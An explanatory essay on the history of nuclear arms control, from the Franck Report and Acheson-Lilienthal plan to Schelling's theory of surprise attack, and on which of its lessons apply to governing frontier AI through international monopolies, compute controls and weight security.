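# Nuclear arms control as a precedent for AI: how scientists and strategists built the idea, and what of it applies to AI

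## The weapons, the expert groups and the question about AI

Nuclear arms control is military cooperation between rival states to make nuclear war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. Its best-known results are treaties, including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests everywhere but underground and the 1972 limit on defences against long-range missiles. Small groups of scientists and strategists, mostly American, worked out most of the ideas behind those treaties between 1944 and 1961, first inside the wartime bomb project and later at research institutes, universities and unofficial conferences.

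Some AI researchers now treat that history as a model. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI researchers should take a leading role in arms control research because arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before. To judge that argument, readers need to know something about the weapons and the scientists and strategists who thought about them.

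### The weapons

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atomic nuclei. When a neutron splits a nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Only a few materials, called fissile materials, can sustain this reaction fast enough to explode. The two that matter in practice are uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, and plutonium, which a nuclear reactor produces from the common form of uranium. Enriched uranium has a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium.

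Getting this material was the hard part. In *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the history of the project that the US government released six days after Hiroshima, Smyth lists three questions that decided the course of the work in 1940 and 1941, including whether anyone could separate uranium-235 on a large scale. Separation took enormous plants, so early proposals for control concentrated on ores and plants more than on finished bombs.

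A nuclear bomb needs surprisingly little fissile material. In *The Franck Report* of June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the wartime US bomb programme, tried to forecast the weapons of ten years later (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They assumed a bomb containing 20 kilograms of fissile material, with the whole explosion coming from the 6% that would split, little more than one kilogram. They estimated that it would equal 20,000 tons of TNT and destroy about three square miles of a city. Their date was too cautious, as the Nagasaki bomb had roughly that force two months later.

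A hydrogen bomb, or thermonuclear bomb, uses a fission explosion to make light hydrogen nuclei fuse. Hydrogen bombs were about 1,000 times more powerful than fission bombs, according to von Hippel (2024) in *Not just Oppenheimer*. One American test in the Pacific in 1954 had the force of 15 million tons of TNT. Its fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat severe radiation sickness, and one of them died. Atmospheric testing then became a political issue around the world.

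Until the late 1950s, aircraft were the only practical way to carry such bombs between continents, and a bomber needs an airfield and takes hours to arrive. Then both superpowers began to deploy intercontinental missiles. An intercontinental missile carries its warhead into space, and the warhead then falls to the ground under gravity (Gronlund 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). The trip takes about half an hour, and nobody can recall the missile after launch.

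Deterrence means persuading a possible attacker that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking. With nuclear weapons, much depends on who shoots first. A first strike aims to destroy the enemy's nuclear forces before they leave the ground. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. A country with a thousand bombers on a few well-known airfields may have almost no second strike, so it may deter an attacker less than a country with fifty missiles that nobody can find.

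Franck and his committee saw part of this in 1945. They wrote that a bigger stockpile "will not make us safe from sudden attack" and that a rival might strike because it feared being outgunned. But they imagined an enemy hiding bombs in American cities in advance, and they proposed scattering the country's industry and population if no international agreement was reached. The idea of protecting the retaliatory force came in the 1950s.

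An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is an interceptor that tries to destroy an incoming warhead. The Soviet Union began placing interceptors around Moscow in 1962, and the United States planned a system later in the decade. The interceptors of the time were too inaccurate to work with ordinary explosives, so they carried nuclear warheads too. Even a system meant to defend cities can give a rival reason to build more missiles, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles the rival had left after a first strike. Gronlund reports that some American scientists had reached this conclusion in the 1960s, but their Soviet counterparts did not accept it at first.

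### Four kinds of expert group

The people who worked on these problems met in several settings, which differed in who chose the members, what secrets those members could see and who read their conclusions.

The members of a committee inside a weapons laboratory are building the thing they worry about. They know the facts before almost anyone else, and they depend on their employer for permission to speak. The Franck committee is the standard example. The laboratory's director let James Franck organise it, and its members said they had no authority on national policy, calling themselves "a small group of citizens cognizant of a grave danger". Their paper was secret. The surviving original is number two of six copies, and a military censor permanently inked out some of its sentences.

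Members of a secret government panel see classified material and write for a reader with the power to act, but the official who commissions the panel sets the question. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State formed a committee on atomic energy under Dean Acheson, and five consultants did most of its work. David Lilienthal, a public administrator, chaired the consultants, who included Oppenheimer, the former head of the laboratory that designed the bomb. They deliberated in private and finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) in about two months. Unusually for such a panel, the State Department then printed the report and sold it for 20 cents.

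Participants in academic summer studies and year-round seminars have less access than members of government panels, but more time and more freedom to publish. In the summer of 1960, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society near Boston, brought scientists, economists and lawyers together to work on arms control. *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, grew out of that summer's work. The academic groups and government panels overlapped, since many of the professors also advised Washington.

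Scientists from rival states met for a different purpose, to find out whether an argument that convinced Americans would convince anyone in Moscow. The best known of these meetings are the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, named after the Canadian village where the first one was held in 1957. Participants spoke as individuals and could not commit their governments, though some advised those governments at home. Diplomats call such unofficial contacts Track II dialogue.

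Some institutions, such as the RAND Corporation, fit none of these descriptions well. RAND was a research institute funded mainly by US Air Force contracts, and it worked year-round and often in secret. People also moved between settings. Glenn Seaborg signed the Franck Report at 33 and ran the US Atomic Energy Commission in the 1960s. Eugene Rabinowitch, who drafted the report, became founding editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, where many of these arguments later appeared. This overlap makes it hard to credit an idea to any one group.

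The table starts with the Chicago laboratory in 1944 because *The Manhattan Project*, an online history of the bomb programme, traces serious American planning for atomic energy after the war to a paper by the laboratory's scientists that year.

| Date | Group | Setting | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1944 | Chicago laboratory scientists | Weapons laboratory | *Prospectus on Nucleonics*, with a call for an international organisation to prevent nuclear conflict |
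| June 1945 | Franck committee | Weapons laboratory | A warning of an arms race, and a proposal to demonstrate the bomb before using it |
| March 1946 | Acheson's board of consultants | Government panel | A plan for an international authority over the dangerous parts of atomic energy |
| 1954 | RAND study of air bases | Research institute | The finding that a surprise attack could destroy US bombers on their overseas bases |
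| 1957 | Gaither panel | Government panel | A secret report to President Eisenhower on the exposure of US bombers to missile attack |
| From 1957 | Pugwash conferences | Scientists of rival states | Regular unofficial contact between Soviet and Western scientists |
| 1958 | Geneva Conference of Experts | Scientists of rival states, here on official business | A joint design for a network to detect nuclear tests |
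| 1960 | American Academy summer study | Academic study | The case for arms control as something distinct from disarmament |
| 1963 | US, Soviet and British governments | Treaty | The Limited Test Ban Treaty |
| From 1964 | Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group | Scientists of rival states | Private discussion of why both sides should limit missile defences |
| 1972 | US and Soviet governments | Treaty | The ABM Treaty, which after a 1974 protocol left each side one site with 100 interceptors |

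Von Hippel compares those 100 interceptors with the roughly 10,000 warheads that each country was on its way to deploying on long-range missiles, more than either side could hope to stop.

### Frontier AI and its builders

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Compute is the chips and computing power used to train and run them. A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy and enough compute can run or alter the model.

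Compute is the closest thing AI has to fissile material, though AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* makes that comparison only to argue that AI has no true equivalent. Model weights have no obvious counterpart in the nuclear case, and some developers give them away. Krywko's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI plans to release the weights of its Kimi K3 model for others to host and modify, while the leading American developers keep theirs private.

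Private companies build the frontier models. In the United States the leaders are Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts these three with a changing group of dozens in China. In December 2026 the White House's AI task force met with six companies that had signed an accord with the administration: the three leaders, Meta, SpaceX and the chipmaker Nvidia (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

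The leading AI developers have only a short lead over the rest. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how much earlier a publicly available closed model had reached the same score as each of the best models with public weights. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American model with public weights, was 177 days behind. Companies may hold stronger models in private, so the true gap could be larger. Still, the measured gaps are much shorter than the nuclear lead the Franck committee expected the United States to have. It thought other nations would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level.

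### Three claims

The case for using the nuclear experts as a model for AI rests on three claims: that expert groups developed the concepts of arms control, that these concepts changed policy, and that a similar process could shape the governance of AI. Each claim needs its own test, since any one could be false even if the other two are true.

The political scientist Emanuel Adler, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), credits an American network of experts with a key role in creating both the international understanding of nuclear arms control and its practice. Contemporaries were less sure what the experts contributed. Herman Wolk, a historian at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the US bomber and missile force, wrote *Scientists, Politics, and the Bomb* (1962) for Air & Space Forces Magazine. His main example was the quarrel between the physicists Hans Bethe and Edward Teller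 over a test ban. By Wolk's account, scientists agreed that a country could muffle a small underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Bethe still favoured a treaty because he thought the Soviet negotiators were sincere, while Teller opposed one because he thought nobody could police it.

Wolk was hardly neutral, given his employer, but his example is a good one. It means the first claim has to cover more than physics, because the experts also made political judgements about how much risk a country should accept. Their training gave them no special authority on that question.

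The second claim is harder to establish. The table shows that most of the ideas came before the treaties, as the claim requires, but that order is weak evidence for it. The United States dropped atomic bombs on two Japanese cities within two months of the Franck Report. In 1967 President Johnson approved a missile defence although his science advisers told him that an enemy could easily defeat it and that it would provoke a Soviet build-up. Opinion in Congress turned against the system only after residents of American suburbs protested against having nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes. Von Hippel thinks the scientists mattered a good deal, but he also gives the suburban protests a large share of the credit. A fair test of the claim requires knowing what officials would have done without the experts, and this can be only partly established from the archives.

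The third claim, about AI, could be false even if the other two are true, because AI differs from nuclear weapons in its technology, its owners and its pace of change. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take up the task, but they concede that it may be too early for AI arms control because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. They also note that New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026.

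## International control of the atom, 1944 to 1946

International control was a 1940s proposal for an international authority to own or run the dangerous parts of atomic energy: the uranium mines, the plants that made fissile material and the research on bombs. Governments would keep everything else, including their armies.

Two rival proposals circulated at the same time. Under inspection of national programmes, each country would run its own mines and reactors, promise not to make bombs and let foreigners check. The other proposal was world government, which would require nations to give up much more. An essay in Inkstick, an online magazine on security policy, describes four scientists at Oak Ridge, the uranium enrichment site in Tennessee, who thought nations should hand over even the power to declare war and keep armies. They wrote to 154 leading figures, mostly American and British,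 asking for advice on setting up such a government. More than 100 replied, and the group finished its report in 1947, after the narrower plan had failed at the United Nations.

### From the laboratories to the State Department

The Chicago laboratory's *Prospectus on Nucleonics* of 1944 was an early call from inside the bomb project for international control. It is usually called the Jeffries report, after Zay Jeffries, the industrial scientist who led the work. The report, whose contributors included Enrico Fermi and James Franck, said that scientists had a "moral responsibility" to inform the public and to work for international supervision of nuclear energy.

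The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt that August, and urged both men to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb and start negotiating. He had escaped from occupied Denmark in 1943 and had seen at Los Alamos, the bomb-design laboratory, how close the Americans were to building one. In a memorandum for Roosevelt he argued that only an agreement could prevent an arms race, and that it would require great openness about industry and military preparations. He thought no country would accept such openness without a guarantee of common security in return. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the episode's lessons for AI governance, that Bohr gave no details of inspection, timing or the disposal of existing bombs. Roosevelt showed some interest in talking to Stalin. Churchill refused and, according to von Hippel,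 told his science adviser that Bohr "ought to be confined".

A year later the Franck committee tied international control to the decision whether to use the bomb on Japan. It argued that a country that prepared such a weapon in secret and used it without warning would struggle to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. It added that people who thought control hopeless had even more reason to delay using the bomb, since its use would start the arms race.

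The government's committee on the bomb asked Oppenheimer, Fermi and two other senior physicists whether a demonstration could end the war. They answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end it. Von Hippel objects that the committee's question was too narrow because it left out what the Soviet Union would conclude from a surprise attack.

Leo Szilard, one of the seven men who signed the Franck Report, tried again in July with a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published the terms of surrender and Japan had refused them. Seventy scientists at the Chicago laboratory signed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *American Scientists and Nuclear Weapons Policy* credits the Franck Report with seventy signatures, apparently confusing it with the petition.

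The Franck committee also sketched two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents living at the mines, so that no country had enough to produce fissile material on a large scale. This would also rule out nuclear power. Or countries could produce as much fissile material as they liked while the board tracked every pound of uranium. This would require more trust, because a country that broke away could quickly turn its stock of fissile material into bombs.

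Officials had been moving in the same direction. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years, and suggested international inspection. In November 1945 Bush proposed proceeding in stages. Countries would first share basic science, then accept inspection, and finally the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of this after finding that the American monopoly was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. In December Stalin agreed to a UN Atomic Energy Commission, and the United States now needed a plan to put before it.

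### Seven weeks of work

Acheson's committee appointed its board of five consultants on 23 January 1946. David Lilienthal ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. Chester Barnard was president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company. Charles Thomas was a vice-president of the chemical company Monsanto, and Harry Winne was a vice-president of General Electric. Oppenheimer was the only nuclear physicist. The other four had made their careers in large technical organisations, which may help explain why the board designed an organisation of that kind.

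The consultants worked almost full time for a little over seven weeks. They toured Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, questioned scientists, geologists and engineers, and met almost continuously from 25 February. Acheson's committee, whose members included Bush, Conant and General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan Project's military head, saw a draft in early March. The consultants finished on 16 March after two more rounds of discussion.

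At first the consultants expected only to list the options, not to recommend one. Within a month they had agreed on the essentials of a plan, and they believed others who studied the facts for as long would agree too. That was a large assumption, because no Soviet representative had taken part in their study. Barnard and colleagues also wrote that they had not tried to discuss how to win other countries' consent.

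### The case against inspection alone

Their argument began with the fact that a country that wants nuclear power and one that wants bombs must take most of the same steps. Both mine uranium, refine it and produce fissile material. A treaty that forbids only the bomb therefore depends on each country's good faith until very late in the process.

The consultants unanimously rejected their starting idea, which was to rely mainly on inspectors to detect a country's turn to weapons. A country could divert material at any stage, so inspectors would have to watch every stage. The consultants cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant for enriching uranium would need 300 inspectors. Those inspectors would have to check people as well as instruments, and keep track of where scientists, probably including students, worked. The consultants expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone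 else would.

The consultants also doubted that inspectors could keep up. Inspectors would not know how to look for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of, and people who only inspect soon know less than the people they are inspecting. Good scientists would not want the job either. The consultants compared the likely recruits with the men who had joined squads to enforce Prohibition.

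The Acheson-Lilienthal Report (1946) argued that inspection alone would fail, mainly because of rivalry between countries. If countries may lawfully stockpile uranium and plutonium, each will worry about what the others could do with theirs, and that worry may lead it to start a secret weapons programme. In the report's view, hiring more inspectors would not reduce that worry.

### What the authority would own

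The consultants wanted the United Nations to create an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous work itself. To decide what was dangerous, they asked whether an activity solved any of the three main problems of making a bomb:

- getting the raw material
- turning it into enough fissile material of the right quality
- making a weapon from that material

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the main problems of making atomic weapons, or could do so after small changes to the equipment. An international authority would take over uranium mining, enrichment, plutonium production and research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers in medicine and, with a licence, run small research reactors and some power reactors. The State Department consultants expected the line between safe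 and dangerous activities to move as the science changed, and wanted the authority to keep re-examining it.

A clever part of the plan was that it made violations easier to detect by allowing only the authority to mine uranium. If any country could mine it for peaceful purposes, an inspector who found a mine would still have to find out where the ore was going. Under the plan, anyone else's mine would be a violation, whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants called this a "red light". They conceded that a country might camouflage a single site, but they thought it could not hide every step from mine to bomb if the effort were large enough to be a threat.

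Ownership helped with the staffing problem too. An authority that designed reactors and studied explosives could attract able people and stay ahead of anyone trying to evade it. Its engineers would visit licensed plants to give advice and learn more there than ordinary inspectors could. If the authority suspected a place it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to an international court, which could ask the government to let the authority in.

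A government might still seize the plants on its own territory. The consultants did not think the authority could defend them, and expected any UN guard to be a token one. They proposed instead to spread plants and stockpiles among countries, so that if one government seized its share, the others would have similar facilities. The seizure would also be an unmistakable sign of hostile intent. The plan could not guarantee that no one would ever build a bomb, but if it broke down, its members would have warning and start from similar positions.

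Under the plan, the United States would give up its monopoly in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might shorten a capable country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year. The consultants thought the monopoly would disappear within five to twenty years anyway.

### Technical premises that proved weak

The boundary between safe and dangerous activities depended partly on denaturing, or mixing fissile material with other isotopes so that it still works in a reactor but not in a bomb. The Franck committee had mentioned the idea, and the consultants relied on it to allow power reactors in national or private hands. These reactors would run on denatured fuel leased from the authority, and about half of all nuclear power might then be open to competition.

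Critics questioned denaturing almost at once. On 9 April, twelve days after publishing the report, the State Department announced in a press release (*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, 1946) that Groves had called together leading Manhattan Project scientists to review how much safety denaturing gave. Zaidi and Dafoe state flatly that denaturing is not technically possible. That is fair for plutonium but too harsh for uranium, because uranium-235 diluted with enough of the common isotope cannot make a bomb until someone enriches it again.

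The consultants had written that a country could reverse denaturing by removing the added isotopes in plants smaller than the wartime ones, and that it might take two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few bombs. With plutonium that stayed usable in weapons after denaturing, the warning time would have been much shorter.

Some of their other premises proved wrong. They believed that rich uranium ore occurred only under very special geological conditions, which would limit the area to be searched. Prospectors later found large deposits on several continents. They also thought enrichment plants would probably always be huge and use a lot of power, although they added that this was "not a law of nature". Modern gas centrifuges need far less electricity and are much easier to hide.

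They were also wrong to rule out fusion on earth for the foreseeable future; the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The mistake did less damage to the plan than it might have, because hydrogen bombs depend on a fission explosion, so an authority that really controlled uranium would have controlled them as well.

### What Baruch changed and why the plan failed

The financier Bernard Baruch, who represented the United States on the UN commission, revised the plan before presenting it on 14 June 1946. His speech opened with a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, a short history for the Carnegie Endowment).

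Baruch's version would have removed the veto of the Security Council's permanent members on atomic matters. Violators would have faced "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. The original plan had relied more on openness and cooperation than on punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch also made a survey of Soviet resources the first step, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets before the United States gave up much. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have left early without losing much.

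According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Baruch also moved mining and refining from the authority to private industry. This changed a central part of the consultants' design. With companies lawfully mining uranium, inspectors would again have had to track where the ore went.

Historians disagree about Baruch's motives. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he wanted to look like more than a messenger for other people's work, and that he also wanted to reduce the risk to the United States and perhaps to protect business. They also cite a historian who thinks Baruch designed the plan as propaganda.

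The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with nearly the opposite plan. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each would punish violations under its own law, and the veto would stay. The Americans refused, since they would have had to disarm early with little assurance that others would comply. Baruch fought hardest over the veto, although it probably mattered very little, because the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement was war, whatever the voting rule. In December ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively defeated it.

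Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure of international control "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. On this view, Baruch's changes to the plan hardly mattered. The United States and the Soviet Union had conflicting interests around the world, and by the middle of 1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. Stalin had started a bomb programme in 1943 and had given it much higher priority after Hiroshima. The Federation of American Scientists adds that the Soviet Union wanted its own bomb before accepting a plan that might leave the United States as the only country with one.

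Other writers think the outcome was less inevitable. The Inkstick article argues that the scientists' movement shows a different nuclear future was possible. Hatz (2025) reports in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) conclude the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to make American dominance permanent. If so, a fairer plan might have done better.

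The evidence favours the pessimists, though less firmly than the word "overdetermined" suggests. Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledge that historians have written much less about the Soviet side, and that this is a single case whose outcome one large shock could have changed. But the imbalance that Moscow disliked was in the plan before Baruch changed it. Like Baruch, the consultants had put control of raw materials first, and their plan let the United States go on making bombs after the authority began work. Stalin seems unlikely to have opened his uranium deposits to foreign geologists on those terms. Oppenheimer still defended the proposals in September 1947, but told an audience at the National War College that the basis for US-Soviet control was disappearing.

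Bohr's earlier approach is harder to judge. He wanted to talk to Moscow before anyone had used the bomb, and nobody tried it.

### An international monopoly on AI

Zaidi and Dafoe are encouraged that officials took such a radical plan seriously. Influential people in a country with a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever made considered giving it up. Zaidi and Dafoe think such openness requires a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in world politics. In 1946 people had just lived through a world war and had seen what the bomb did to two cities. AI has produced nothing so vivid, and many of its possible accidents are harder to picture.

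The best-known proposal for governing AI that draws on nuclear arms control follows the model that the consultants rejected. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) recounts that three of OpenAI's founders called for an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" in 2023, and that the UN Secretary-General supported the idea. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects programmes that countries own. Inspection has improved greatly since 1946, but an AI agency like it would still face the consultants' question of how inspectors could know as much as the companies they inspect.

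Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) revive the idea of ownership in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. One of their four ways to govern military uses of advanced AI is an "International Monopoly", in which a single organisation controls the most advanced systems. They argue that such a monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a treaty that limits what each country may develop, though it might weaken national sovereignty. The 1946 reasoning explains why the monitoring would be less intrusive. An inspector who only has to establish that a forbidden project exists can ask fewer questions than one who has to judge what a permitted project is for.

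Emery-Xu and his co-authors know of no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. They add that powerful states fear a rival will cheat or capture the institution. They conclude that it is too soon to say whether a monopoly, a verified treaty or a ban on spreading the technology is the most feasible.

More recent writers have been less enthusiastic about a monopoly. Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that researchers mostly treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that rivals will not regard a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, which would be an obvious problem for an international project with an American company at its centre. *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), a commentary on what the Baruch Plan means for superintelligent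 AI, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, also concludes from the plan's failure that countries resist giving up sovereignty, but wants agreements designed to make them more willing to do so.

Hatz also mentions proposals for an AI research system modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. A shared laboratory would be much easier to create because nobody would have to stop anything. But it would leave the rivalry in place, since companies and governments could take part and continue developing their own frontier models.

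A real monopoly would need an equivalent of the consultants' list of dangerous activities. AI developers need algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hard to police, as Emery-Xu and his co-authors note, while only a few companies can make some of the equipment and parts that advanced chips require. The natural candidate for a dangerous activity is therefore a very large training run, with chips in place of uranium. Under the consultants' test, research on better training methods would also count as dangerous, because it too solves one of the developer's main problems, but few governments would agree to make that research illegal outside one organisation.

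Uranium was also easier to control because, as the consultants noted, it had little commercial use in 1946, so an authority could take over the supply without disturbing the economy. AI chips are in demand everywhere. Under the 1946 plan, an unknown uranium mine would have been a violation in itself, but a large data centre could be an ordinary business, so an inspector would have to learn what is running inside. For an unknown data centre to be a warning sign in itself, the authority would have to own every large cluster of AI chips, including those that serve ordinary customers. It would also have to take them from private companies, whereas in 1946 the American plants already belonged to the government.

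Even then, the size of a dangerous training run would change as developers learned to do more with less compute, so the authority would need something like the consultants' power to keep redrawing the line.

Letting people use a model over the internet without giving them its weights is roughly analogous to denaturing. It works as long as the owner keeps the weights secure. Releasing the weights of a model with built-in safeguards is much closer to the plutonium case, since anyone who has the weights can try to train the safeguards out.

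Seizure may be the hardest problem. If a government took over an international data centre on its territory, the other members would notice, and they could have similar centres on their own territory, as the consultants proposed for plutonium plants. A thief who copied model weights, however, would leave the originals in place and, with enough chips, could start using the copy almost immediately. The authority could keep the balance by giving every member a copy in advance, but every member would then hold the weights that the monopoly was supposed to keep from national governments.

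## Stability against surprise attack

Strategic stability means that neither of two armed rivals would gain by striking first, even in a crisis. American strategists took up the idea in the 1950s, after efforts at international control had failed and the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb. They could no longer hope to keep nuclear weapons out of national control, so they asked what would stop two nuclear powers from using them.

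Two countries can deter each other and still lack stability. A threat of retaliation deters a leader who is thinking of starting a war for gain. It may fail with a leader who wants peace but believes the enemy is about to attack, because that leader expects a war either way. Suppose each country can destroy the other's cities, but both park their bombers in the open. Deterrence holds in quiet times, but in a crisis each country has a reason to attack before it loses its bombers.

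Stability also differs from equality of forces, as an example in Schelling's *The strategy of conflict* (1960) shows. In the example, each missile has an even chance of destroying the enemy missile it targets, and a country needs about 100 surviving missiles to retaliate.

| Missiles on each side | Missiles an attacker must fire to leave the other side about 100 |
|---|---|
| 200 | 200 |
| 400 | 800 |
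| 800 | 2,400 |

The two sides have equal numbers of missiles in every row, but an attacker has enough to try a first strike only when each side has 200. Cutting both forces from 800 to 200 would therefore make a first strike more tempting. The example assumes one warhead per missile. From 1970 the United States deployed missiles with several warheads, each of which could threaten several enemy missiles.

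### From bomber bases to Geneva

The concern with surprise attack began with American bombers. In 1954, Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician at RAND, led a study of where the Air Force should keep them. The overseas bases were close to Soviet targets, but Soviet bombers could reach them just as easily. The study recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using the foreign bases mainly for refuelling. A second report, in September 1956, concluded that preventing a surprise attack "requires protected airpower", according to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the stability idea. Wohlstetter wanted shelters and more scattered bases, but thought the best protection was to get the bombers into the air within minutes of an alarm.

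President Eisenhower had meanwhile asked James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to assemble a panel on the same danger. The Killian panel's report, in February 1955, urged faster work on long-range missiles and early warning, and expected a time when an attack by either side would end in mutual destruction. In *The emergence of cooperation*, Adler quotes McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, who called the report "one of the most influential in the history of American nuclear policy".

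In May 1956 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published two articles on designing forces for deterrence, one by Warren Amster, who worked for the missile maker Convair, and one by the physicist Chalmers Sherwin. According to Wilson, Sherwin's "truly stable state" was one in which a country's own cities and nuclear forces were safe and the enemy's were exposed. This is quite different from the later definition of "stable", because an enemy in that position would have a strong reason to strike early.

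The Gaither committee, a secret panel of 1957, first considered whether to build fallout shelters and then took on nuclear strategy as a whole. It recommended that bombers be ready to leave within 7 to 22 minutes, depending on the base. Strategic Air Command was by then placing as many as a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. But Jerome Wiesner, the electrical engineer who directed the committee's staff, became convinced that no amount of defence could protect the American people in a nuclear war, and he began working for disarmament.

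Wohlstetter's 1956 report admitted that a force that ignored false alarms might also ignore a real one. The Air Force therefore adopted his "fail-safe" procedure, in which bombers would take off on a warning, fly to a fixed point and turn back unless they received a further order. Fast take-off protected the bombers, but the Soviet Union might mistake such a flight for an attack and launch its own. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles raised this possibility in April 1958, and Gromyko, by then the Soviet foreign minister, raised it in public the same month. Gromyko had read a press report that American bombers had taken off because meteorites and birds had shown up on radar screens, and he imagined two alerted bomber fleets meeting over the Arctic.

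In July 1958 the Soviet government accepted Eisenhower's proposal for a conference of experts on surprise attack. Delegations from five Western and five Eastern countries met in Geneva from 10 November to 18 December but could not agree on an agenda. The Western experts wanted a technical discussion of which weapons could deliver a surprise attack and how inspectors could watch them. The Soviet side also wanted to discuss political steps, including smaller forces in central Europe and a ban on nuclear weapons in both German states. Soviet officials saw inspection without disarmament as a way to collect targets. Adler cites the Norwegian scholar Johan Holst, who observed that the Western experts often expected to persuade the other side by logical argument.

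Even so, Adler thinks the American community of arms control experts formed around this conference, largely because of the preparations in Washington. The preparations brought together the physicists who advised Eisenhower, who knew about radar and missiles, and the RAND strategists, who had spent years studying how a war might start. RAND wrote background papers and supplied part of the delegation, with Wohlstetter as an adviser. Schelling attended a special meeting in Washington that October. The two groups acquired a common vocabulary because they had to produce an American position on one problem.

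Schelling gave the problem of surprise attack much of the credit for a change in thinking about arms control. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, Schelling (1960) pointed out that measures against surprise attack were compatible with a national military policy. A general who would never support disarmament might accept an agreement with the enemy that made his own bombers safer.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear

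Schelling had worked out his theory in London between February and April 1958, before he knew much about RAND's research. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958) begins with a homeowner who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to shoot.

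An example with invented numbers shows why protected forces matter. Suppose a country suffers 0 units of harm in peace and 100 if the enemy strikes first. If the enemy's weapons are exposed, the country suffers 60 by striking first, because few of those weapons survive to retaliate.

| | Exposed forces | Protected forces |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of peace | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of suffering a first strike | 100 | 100 |
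| Cost of striking first | 60 | 95 |
| Chance of enemy attack above which striking first costs less | 60% | 95% |

If the country waits, its expected loss is 100 multiplied by the chance that the enemy attacks. At a 50% chance, its expected loss is 50 if it waits and 60 if it strikes, so it waits. Above 60%, it does better to strike.

Now suppose a false radar alarm raises one government's estimate of the chance of attack from 40% to 65%, so that it prefers to strike. Its rival, knowing about the alarm, can work this out and now expects an attack, so it too prefers to strike, which makes the first government's fear correct. With protected forces, the same alarm leaves the first government far below its threshold of 95%. The rival can work that out too, so it has no reason to hurry.

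A country has more to lose by striking first if its enemy's weapons are protected, because the enemy can use them to retaliate. So each country has an interest in the other's nuclear forces being safe from attack. This was the theory's most surprising conclusion, and the hardest to persuade soldiers to accept.

The illustration depends on several assumptions:

- Both countries face the same costs, and each knows the other's.
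- Leaders can estimate the chance of an attack, put war and peace on a single scale and choose the lower expected cost.
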